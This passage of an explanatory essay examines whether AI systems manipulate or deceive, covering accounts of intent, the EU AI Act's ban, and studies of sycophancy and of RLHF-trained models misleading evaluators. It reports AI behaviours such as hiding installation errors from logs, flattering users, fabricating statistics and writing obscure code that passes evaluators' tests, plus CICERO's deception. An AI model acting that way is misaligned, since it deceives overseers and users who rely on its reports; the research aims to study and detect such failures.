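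$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi}\mid W}\Big].$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from choosing $\pi$. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances $W$, the outcomes $Y$ still turned out as they do under $\pi$. If the alternative is then at least as good, $Y$ was the reason for choosing $\pi$. A further condition is that $Y$ and $W$ contain nothing superfluous, which excludes side effects. If a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys a neighbour's car, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew it would burn.

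Ward and colleagues apply this to a recommender that scores 1 if a user watches and 0 otherwise. Half the users want comedy and half want drama. They all watch what they want, but they also all watch addictive content. Always showing addictive content scores 1. Always showing comedy averages 0.5, but it would also score 1 if the drama fans were guaranteed to watch anyway. The condition holds, so the recommender intends the drama fans to watch. Comparing addictive content with always showing drama shows that it also intends the comedy fans to watch.

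A recommender that gives everyone what they prefer also scores 1, and by the same reasoning it intends people to watch. Intending a reaction is therefore not enough for manipulation, which also depends on how the system brings the reaction about.

In the tenant's case, the assistant's reply affects what she believes, and her belief affects the rating she gives. A system that planned to raise its rating this way would intend her to believe that she can move out early. It would not intend the belief to be *false*, because nothing it writes can change the lease, and by this definition an agent can intend only what it thinks it can affect. Even a system that plans could therefore mislead her without intending a falsehood. It would aim to convince her and be indifferent to whether she was right, much as Klenk describes.

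Nobody can directly read a large language model's utility and causal model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. It counts an outcome as intended if the system behaves differently once that outcome is guaranteed. When a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for help. After he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him help.

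The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Naming the explosive in English probably alerted the model to what it was translating, or made it weigh safety more heavily, but a naive reading of the test would suggest that it had intended to teach him. The test works best for agents that adapt almost perfectly to every change, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent language models do this.

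### Four things called intent

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for different things:

- A conscious aim, such as a fraudster's.
- A represented goal that guides planning. Park and colleagues describe CICERO, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, which agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England to defend it. They call this premeditated deception, whether or not the program was conscious of anything.
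- Behaviour that adapts so as to secure an effect. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It kept hinting until the user said the word, and persisted when the user said "apple" instead.
- A history of selection for the effect. The orchid's scent and the robot hand's position in front of the camera both persisted because they worked.

A history of selection for an outcome does not always go with an intention to bring it about. The agent trained to collect a coin ran to the end of the level even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. It had been selected for getting coins, but by Ward and colleagues' test it did not intend to get them. GPT-4's hints about bananas show intent without that history of selection, since they came from an instruction and presumably not from any training on bananas.

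The flattering chatbot was, by definition, selected for flattery. Experiments are needed to determine whether it also adapts its flattery to secure approval, or plans to. It might flatter out of something like habit, and continue even when the user's approval was already certain.

In *Algorithmic Intent*, Zack Davis (2020) proposes a broad term for the cases without a conscious aim. A system has algorithmic intent, on his account, when its behaviour systematically steers events towards outcomes it can be said to prefer. One sign is that the behaviour resists disturbance, as when a woman sorting books sorts them again after someone scrambles them. Davis contrasts a random mistake, such as forgetting to carry the one in a sum, with a father who "loses control" and shouts at his son. The father tends to shout exactly when talking calmly is not getting him what he wants, whereas the arithmetic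 mistake serves no purpose and stops when someone points it out.

Davis would say, without adding "quasi-", that a firefly deceives when it copies another species' mating signal. He also imagines a company that has an AI write many advertisements and runs whichever sells best. If that advertisement made a false claim, he would not want a court to accept the defence that no human had consciously intended to deceive.

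A commenter, Viliam, objected that this stretches the word to cover any optimisation, so that a pale-skinned man would "intend" to catch more vitamin D, and that readers would import the ordinary meaning without noticing. Another commenter, Said Achmiz, replied by citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which talk of intent is appropriate only where it makes behaviour much simpler to describe and predict. It doesn't do that for skin colour. This reply deals with Viliam's example but not his worry about connotations. "Intent" suggests guilt to most people, and a phrase such as "selected for" conveys the useful part of the meaning without suggesting guilt.

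### How the verdicts differ

The table applies five of these accounts to the cases. It assumes that the doctor's patients and the smokers end up with accurate beliefs.

| Case | Intention to trick | Functional deception | Systematic false beliefs | Indifference to reasons | Algorithmic deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo chick | No | Yes | Yes, if warblers have beliefs | Yes, judged by function | Yes |
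| Flattering chatbot | No, unless it has intentions | Yes, if it misleads | Yes, if it misleads | Yes | Yes, if it misleads |
| Reassuring doctor | No | No | No | Depends on her reason | No |
| Frightening warning | No | No | No | Depends on the agency's reason | No |
| Pleasing error | No | No | No | No | No |

The accounts differ on the cuckoo and the chatbot because some of them require a manipulator to have a mind. They differ on the doctor and the warning because only Klenk's can count influence as manipulation when it leaves people correctly informed. If the doctor is reassuring so that a frightened patient can take in the diagnosis, she is helping him to see his reasons. If she is reassuring only because calm patients ask fewer questions, then by Klenk's definition she is manipulating him, even though everything she says is true. Whether the warning is manipulative likewise depends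 on whether the agency chose the picture to make a real danger vivid or would have used any picture that worked.

The chance error is not manipulation under any of the five accounts, but the same error may not be due to chance later. If the tenant gives the wrong answer a thumbs-up and training then makes such answers more common, a later version of the assistant may give the same answer because it pleases users. That would be functional deception even though the text is identical, so reading one reply is not enough to classify it.

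Blame for manipulation depends most on human intentions. It makes no sense to blame a cuckoo for tricking other birds into raising its chicks. But a chatbot's developers can be at fault whether or not the chatbot has intentions, because they may have meant to mislead users or been careless about how the product won approval.

How to detect manipulation depends on the kind of intent involved. A plan to manipulate might show up in a model's internal workings or in the reasoning it writes out before replying. A manipulative habit that training selected may involve no plan, so an investigator who looked only for a plan could wrongly clear the system. To find the habit, she would have to compare users' beliefs with the facts, or compare versions of the model trained on different rewards.

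The remedy also differs. Changing the reward addresses the source of a habit that training selected. Blocking one trick, as the white lines did for the robot hand, may be enough if the system has only that trick, but a system that adapts to secure approval may find another.

### What European law requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of substantially distorting how people behave. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

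The words "or the effect" mean that nobody need have intended the distortion, but "purposefully" seems to require intent. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (published on 4 February 2025, according to Agence Europe) resolve this by reading "purposefully" objectively. The word then covers techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choice or that "objectively aim" to do so. The objective may be that of the company that provides the system, whoever deploys it, or the system itself.

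The Commission explicitly includes in the ban systems that manipulate people without human intent. Its examples are a system that learns manipulative techniques from training data full of them, and one that learns them because manipulation can "game" RLHF. It treats deceptive techniques similarly if a system learns them because they improve its performance. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban, provided the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. Chance falsehoods from a chatbot may also be exempt, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

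In practice this is close to the functional accounts, since it distinguishes what a system has learned to do from what it does by chance. The Act also differs from Carroll and colleagues on covertness. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even when people are aware of a technique but cannot resist it.

Responsibility under the guidelines depends largely on what harm the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen and what it did to prevent it. For example, a well-being chatbot might exploit users' vulnerabilities and push them to exercise without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably have expected some users to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and had not taken appropriate precautions, the ban would apply even though the provider meant to improve their health.

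A chatbot that learned to flatter could therefore fall under the ban even if nobody intended the flattery. Most flattery would not, because it doesn't cause significant harm. The tenant might have a stronger case if she lost several months' rent, but a regulator would still have to show that the assistant's answer was more than an incidental mistake. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Freshfields points out, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. The Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly, because a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

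## The argument that optimising for approval favours manipulation

A chatbot can learn to flatter people without planning to, because training keeps whatever earned approval. Four premises lead from there to the broader claim that optimising for approval favours manipulation:

1. The score used in training depends on human judgement.
2. Human judgement has exploitable errors.
3. The system can find outputs that trigger those errors, sometimes more cheaply than it can find outputs of real quality.
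4. Training reinforces whatever scores well, for whatever reason.

If all four hold, training will tend to make a system better at triggering people's errors. It may also make the system better at serving people, since good outputs earn approval too. Whether users end up worse off depends on how strongly their errors affect the score compared with quality, and on whether triggering errors conflicts with improving quality.

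*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is an early statement of the argument. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on him and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for whatever would persuade him. Neither method helps Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody can quickly measure success at that. Machine learning widens the gap between persuading Bob and helping him decide, because it lets people try far more strategies for persuasion, which they can measure. Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing failures and improving their proxies, but he fears that the systems will eventually become too complex for this to work.

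Stuart Armstrong had earlier made a similar point with a thought experiment in which a computer searches through possible futures while people inspect them and choose the most appealing. A "siren world" looks wonderful on inspection but hides something terrible. A "marketing world" may hide nothing especially bad, but everything in it exists to impress the inspectors. Armstrong argued that an unlimited search would find such worlds even if nobody had designed them, because the highest-scoring future is the one best suited to passing the inspection. He thought a limited search would be safer. Worlds that perfectly exploit the inspectors' weaknesses are much rarer than merely acceptable ones, so people who stop at the first acceptable world will probably avoid the dangerous ones.

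### Picking the best of many

A small calculation shows how much harm selection does by itself. Suppose each output has a value to the user, $V$, and the evaluator misjudges it by an error, $E$, so that its score is $S = V + E$. Let $V$ and $E$ be independent and normally distributed (the familiar bell curve) with a mean of zero. Let $V$ have a variance of 1 and $E$ a variance of $\sigma^2$. Then the expected value of an output with a given score is

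$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S] = \frac{S}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

Software now generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives these results:

| Variance of the error | Expected top score | Part due to value | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
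| 9 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 7.14 |

In the last row, nine-tenths of the winning score is error, so an evaluator who treated the score as the output's true value would greatly overrate it. The output's expected value is still 0.79, compared with zero for one picked at random. Choosing from more outputs also helps, because the best of 10,000 has an expected value of about 1.22, with an error of about 10.96.

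Selecting answers by a flawed judgement therefore isn't necessarily harmful. Here the evaluator's errors lose most of the benefit that an accurate evaluator would have gained, but the selected answers are still slightly better than average. Overrating an answer can still hurt someone who relies on it. A tenant who believes a slightly better answer is excellent, for example, may give notice when she would otherwise have called a lawyer.

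### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if extreme errors are more common than under a bell curve. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when very large values are rare but not vanishingly rare. The Cauchy distribution, a standard example, looks like a bell curve near the middle, but far from the middle its density falls only as the inverse square of the distance.

Suppose an output scores 32. It might have a value of 0, which is average, and an error of 32, or a value of 1 and an error of 31. If errors are normal with a variance of 9, an error of 31 is about 33 times as likely as one of 32, so the high score is good evidence that the output has above-average value. If errors follow the standard Cauchy distribution, an error of 31 is only about 7% more likely than one of 32, so the score is very weak evidence of that.

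With Cauchy errors, the higher-rated of two outputs has an expected value of about 0.24, but this falls to about 0.06 for the highest-rated of 100 and about 0.006 for the highest-rated of 1,000. Beyond a certain point, searching through more outputs finds larger errors instead of better outputs, and the selected output is hardly more valuable than one chosen at random.

It is unclear how often real scores behave like this. A person who gives one to five stars cannot make an error of 32, but a reward model with unbounded scores could if it gave a very high score to some strange output unlike anything its evaluators saw.

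If the errors in approval as a measure of value are independent of value itself, the output with the highest approval has an expected value at least as high as a random output's, even if the errors are heavy-tailed. Optimising for approval can leave users worse off than a random output would only if the things that make an output more pleasing also tend to make it less useful to them.

### Dividing effort between quality and appearance

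Suppose a system has one unit of effort to divide between quality, $q$, and appearance, $a$, so that $q + a = 1$. Effort here could mean space in a reply or the changes that a limited amount of training can make. Evaluators' approval is

$$q + ka,$$

where $k$ is how much approval a unit of appearance earns compared with a unit of quality. If $k$ is 1.2, pure quality scores 1 and pure appearance scores 1.2. Each bit of effort moved from quality to appearance raises the score, so optimisation moves all of it. A 20% advantage for appearance is enough to eliminate quality altogether.

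This extreme result comes from assuming that effort never has diminishing returns. If approval were $\sqrt{q} + 1.2\sqrt{a}$ instead, it would be highest with about 59% of the effort spent on appearance and 41% on quality. Users would still lose more than half of the quality they could have had.

Checking can reverse the result. Suppose evaluators catch a fraction $c$ of false appearance and give it no credit. In the original version, appearance now earns $1.2(1-c)$ per unit, which is less than quality earns when

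$$c > 1 - \frac{1}{1.2} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

When $k$ is 1.2, quality is the better strategy if evaluators catch more than one fake in six. This threshold rises with the advantage of appearance, to a half when $k$ is 2 and four-fifths when $k$ is 5. If evaluators also punish fakes, so that each one caught loses as much approval as it would have gained, the threshold halves, to one in twelve when $k$ is 1.2.

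Dharna and colleagues give an example that fits this model. A home robot's owner wants everything put away in its proper place, but the robot's reward depends on how little clutter is visible. Pushing things under tables or into the wrong cupboards is presumably quicker than sorting them, so an owner who only glances round the room would train the robot to hide things. Regularly opening the cupboards might make sorting worthwhile.

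The values of $k$ and $c$ vary between tasks. For instance, $c$ is high for code that a programmer runs immediately and low for advice about a lease.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this problem for evaluators who cannot see everything a system did. The evaluator in the paper has no psychological weakness to exploit. She forms a belief about what probably happened from what she observes, and tends to prefer whatever has the higher expected value given that belief. But the training software treats her choices as if she had seen everything.

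Let $J$ be the true average value of a system's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as it looks to the evaluator. RLHF optimises $J_{\text{obs}}$. Let $O$ be the average amount by which she overestimates what happened, counting zero whenever she does not, and let $U$ be the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = O - U.$$

If no behaviour is both truly best and best in the evaluator's eyes, the behaviour that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the one that is truly best. Its $O - U$ must therefore be higher, which means the evaluator overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both.

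Lang and colleagues name the two possibilities. *Deceptive inflation* means that $O$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ both rise compared with the truly best behaviour, so the system looks better partly by making the evaluator overestimate it. *Overjustification* means that $U$ and $J$ both fall, so the system gives the evaluator a fairer view of its good work but does less good overall. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who has one hour a week with her adviser and spends all of it proving how hard she has worked, which leaves no time to plan what comes next. They prove that when each situation always produces the same observation, RLHF's preferred behaviour must show at least one of these faults, unless it is also truly best or the truly best behaviour looks equally good.

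In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the graphics card. The evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add a short instruction to the command that discards any error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. The outcomes are worth the following amounts to her:

- The driver alone is worth 1.
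- The driver and CUDA together are worth 11.
- The driver followed by a visible CUDA failure is worth −4.
- The driver followed by a hidden CUDA failure is worth −5, because she dislikes concealment.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log shows only the driver, she thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure. She therefore values such a log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5.

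| Behaviour | True average | How it looks on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Hiding errors looks best to the evaluator, although logging them openly is better. She disapproves more of a failure she can see than of a blank log she suspects is concealing one. Hiding errors in this way is deceptive inflation, and it leads her to overestimate the result by 1.5 on average, even though she is quite suspicious. It stops winning more approval than open logging only when she thinks more than five in six blank logs conceal a failure.

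Suspicion also has a drawback, however. Suppose CUDA succeeds only one time in ten and she is 90% sure that a blank log conceals a failure. The assistant's best choice is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1, but this leaves a blank log, which she would value at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5 on average, and she would value it accurately, so RLHF favours the attempt even though it will probably fail and stopping would be better. This is overjustification, in which the assistant does worse in order to avoid looking dishonest.

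A system may not need to conceal anything. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation produces no message by default. If evaluators are trusting enough, RLHF favours skipping the installation and letting them assume it worked.

The theorem is about the best behaviour under a score learned from unlimited comparisons, so it doesn't establish that real training will find that behaviour. Lang and colleagues ran their experiments on small simulated tasks with a simulated evaluator. They also tried telling the learning software what the evaluator could and could not see, which led to the best behaviour in three of four cases. It failed in the case tabulated above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices did not reveal how she valued those two possibilities separately.

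### Do developers have to rely on human judgement?

The first premise is the easiest for developers to make false. They can reward a model for writing code that passes tests, or for giving a mathematical answer that matches the known one, without asking anybody's opinion. *Success without dignity* treats the accuracy of the feedback as one of the main factors in the danger. It adds that AI companies have reasons to invest in accuracy apart from any fear of catastrophe, since an assistant that only seems to work is a bad product.

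The argument has little force where developers have a reliable check. But a check covers only what it measures, and automatic checks can have gaps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models have been exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. Much of what people ask assistants for is also hard to check. Nobody can run a test on advice about a marriage, and whether a summary is fair is partly a matter of opinion. For such requests, developers have to fall back on somebody's judgement, or on a model of it.

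### How exploitable is human judgement?

People often judge well, and tricks that work on machines may barely affect them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes pictures altered very slightly to make neural networks misclassify them. The alterations also influenced people, but in one experiment with tiny changes, people chose the answer the alteration favoured only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network chose it about 85% of the time. A developer might therefore hope that most flaws an optimiser finds will be flaws in the reward model that have little effect on people.

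In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program, the adversary, to find weaknesses in human choice without telling it what those weaknesses were. They first recorded people playing simple games and fitted a neural network to predict their choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train the adversary to steer this simulated player. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

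The first game had two squares on a screen. A player picked one and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay, and its aim was to make players prefer one target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't simply put more rewards on the target square. The 157 people tested still picked the target square 70% of the time.

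Simulations showed how the adversary did this. It rewarded the target early, until the player settled on it, and then placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Those rewards counted towards the 25, but the player never saw them. If the player strayed, the adversary briefly made the target more generous. With players who tended to alternate, it learned to put a reward on the other square just after they had tried it and left. George, Iyer and colleagues study such adversaries in *Attractor Inversion*, hoping to detect covert steering. In the two-square task, they find that the significant changes were in the patterns that choices settle towards after unrewarded turns.

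In the second game, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 turns. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols. It spread them through the game but put more near the end, when people make mistakes more often. This schedule raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7.

In the third game, which was about trust, a player received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them with a partner. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, sharply reduced its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, left a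 smaller gap than either of the other partners. The same method can therefore be used to benefit people or to exploit them, depending on the objective.

Dezfouli and colleagues' results support the second premise. They trained adversaries against a model of human players, and the adversaries found regular weaknesses in people's choices. In the two-square game, the adversary steered the simulated player to the target square in 76% of choices and real people in 70%, so most of its influence carried over. The tactics that worked also depended on the player, since an adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm managed only about 58% against the human model.

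The experiments don't show people approving of bad answers. The adversaries had an explicit goal of steering people, the stakes were a few cents, and mistakes increased only slightly in the second game. The players also couldn't discuss the game with anyone or look anything up. Lang and colleagues' evaluator partly fills this gap. She misjudges the installation because she lacks information, not because of any quirk, so training her to avoid known biases would not help.

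### Honesty may be the easiest way to win approval

The third premise seems doubtful for many tasks. A false explanation has to sound right, fit everything else the user knows and hold up under any questions she asks, which a true one often does without special effort. Armstrong considered a version of this objection, that good futures might greatly outnumber siren worlds because it is simpler to make people happy than to make them miserable and also build whatever is needed to hide it.

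He replied that the search selects the highest-scoring world, which need not be of the most common kind. Happy people don't constantly display their happiness, so a world arranged to display happiness can score higher on inspection than a happy one, even if it is much rarer. In the effort model, the honest option may score well and still lose to one that scores slightly better.

Quality and appearance often don't compete, although the reply assumes they do. A system capable enough to write a correct answer and present it attractively may score higher by doing both, and clear presentation is itself useful to the reader. Greater capability could therefore reduce manipulation by making good answers easier to produce. But it could also make persuasive falsehoods easier to produce, so we can't tell in general from this argument whether $k$ rises or falls as systems improve. Manipulation is most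 likely to raise a system's score when a correct answer is hard to produce or unwelcome. For example, the tenant wants to hear that she can leave early, but if her lease doesn't allow it, even a very capable system would be wrong to tell her so.

A system may also never discover a trick that would earn it more approval. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the system tries, so a trick it never tries stays harmless. Whether it tries the trick depends partly on how many outputs it produces during training. If one output in 100,000 contains the trick, 1,000 outputs have about a 1% chance of including it, while a million will include it about ten times. Language models are more likely than the robot hand to find such tricks because they have learned from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery and salesmanship.

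Dharna and colleagues collect 26 cases of surprising behaviour by learning systems, 16 of them newly recounted by the researchers involved. In one, a program sought out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game to feign success. These cases show that systems can find exploits their developers did not foresee, but not how often this happens, because people retell the surprising cases and forget the uneventful runs.

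*What failure looks like* offers a related reassurance about a different danger, systems that seek influence. Training changes successful systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough for the wrong behaviour to improve its score. But Christiano adds that if it becomes that sophisticated, a small step towards seeking influence could improve its score as much as a small step towards the intended goal.

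### Penalties for straying from the starting model

The fourth premise leaves out a common precaution. Developers who use RLHF on a language model often subtract a penalty from the reward as the model drifts from its original behaviour. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new model gives high probability to outputs that the old one would rarely have produced. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the original probability of an output $x$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

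$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{S(x)/\beta}.$$

Training shifts probability towards outputs with higher scores, but a stronger penalty makes the shift smaller. An output that the original model would never produce still has zero probability after training.

The penalty limits how much a model exploits people's errors, but it doesn't distinguish errors from value. In the earlier example with normal errors of variance 9, a penalty of $\beta = 2$ gives an average value of 0.5 and an average error of 4.5. Raising $\beta$ to 10 reduces them to 0.1 and 0.9. This removes most of the exploitation but also most of the improvement for the user, and the error is still nine times the value.

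With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty may hardly restrain the model. If errors follow the Cauchy distribution, about one output in three million scores above a million. If a model produced such outputs 1% of the time, its divergence would be only about 0.1, but its average score would rise by at least 10,000. The average value of those outputs to users would be practically zero. Developers can easily prevent this particular failure by limiting the score.

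The penalty for moving away from the original model is most useful when quality and appearance compete and that model is reasonably honest, because staying close to it preserves some of its honesty. But the penalty works by slowing a change that still raises the score, and developers train models because they want them to change. Experiments are needed to measure how much exploitation occurs at the penalty strengths developers use, including tests of whether trained models mislead their evaluators.

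## Whether models trained on evaluators' judgements learn to mislead them

Researchers first studied how often evaluators prefer wrong answers to right ones. They later tested whether evaluators become easier to fool after a model has trained on judgements like theirs.

### How much evaluators like agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots trained partly on human feedback and found that all five were sycophantic. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

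To find out where the sycophancy came from, the researchers looked at the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which crowdworkers working for Anthropic, which makes Claude, had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

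Sharma and colleagues then used 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. They compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that convincingly agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

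These falsehoods were unusually persuasive because the researchers had prompted a model to agree with the user and kept the best of 4,096 attempts. The comparison therefore shows how evaluators and reward models respond to very convincing wrong answers, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies reduced how often replies agreed with a wrong answer the user had suggested and how often they repeated the user's mistakes. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated more of users' mistakes and slanted its feedback further towards what users said they liked. It was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

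The reward model did leave in sycophancy that better scoring would have removed. In another test, the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and picked the best of 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the replies chosen using the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic, compared with the roughly 25% that would have been if an ideal scorer had always ranked truthful replies highest.

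More recent evidence suggests that evaluators' preference for agreement is fairly weak and often reasonable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out that a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. They had a language model grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim warranted agreement. The replies came from three datasets: Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons, votes from Chatbot Arena (a website where visitors compare two models' replies), and Community Alignment, which collected judgements from annotators in five countries.

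| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Its advantage was often largest when the user's claim was valid. The datasets differed on invalid claims. When these were about morality or relationships, the more agreeable reply led by 23 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2 points in Community Alignment. The instructions may partly explain the difference, since Chatbot Arena's visitors simply pick the reply they like.

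Evaluators don't always favour flattery, but a model may still learn a cruder rule than the one they follow. If most claims in the training data are true, evaluators will usually be right to reward agreement, but the model may learn to agree with false claims as well.

Replacing human evaluators with an automated judge doesn't necessarily solve this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from a language model that graded replies for values such as empathy and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the grading criteria emphasised these values than when they de-emphasised them. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes decreased it.

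### An experiment with real evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model makes evaluators worse at telling its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. They used two tasks whose correct answers they could establish independently, so that they could compare an output's correctness with evaluators' approval and with the training score.

In the reading task, QuALITY, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, it chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. Readers with no time limit had already determined the right answers. In the programming task, APPS, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which numbered 34 on average.

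Wen and colleagues started with two fairly small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained each model to imitate example answers, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

The reading experiment had two training runs, each with a different reward model. The task-specific one imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, while the general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.

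For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people check code. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore gave a program a training score of 1 if it passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

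Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. Both groups saw outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

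| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of these runs, but evaluators approved more of the outputs and accepted many more of the wrong ones. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

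Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The result isn't due to a few gullible people either, since 71% to 90% of the evaluators got worse, depending on the run.

Wen and colleagues also trained directly on correctness and checked the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than with the other training scores. This suggests that flaws in those scores, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

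### How the outputs became more convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, which made it easy to dismiss. After training, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. The model also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

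Its arguments became more consistent too. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training it did this less, and the remaining flaws in its reasoning were harder to spot.

After training, the programming model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. In one case, the evaluator approved a program from the trained model that passed 27% of the full set of tests, but rejected one from the earlier model that passed 58%.

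Incorrect programs also became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that programmers use to organise code. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own tests, and the program was likely to pass them. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

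Some of these changes, such as more consistent arguments and code that doesn't read past the end of a list, would be welcome in a correct answer. But evaluators had been using such slips to spot underlying errors, and training removed many of the slips without fixing the errors.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect wrong programs with a *probe*, a tool that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had been tested on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when its prompt contained a trigger. Given one flawed and one sound program, that probe would rate the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time. Even an improved version did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

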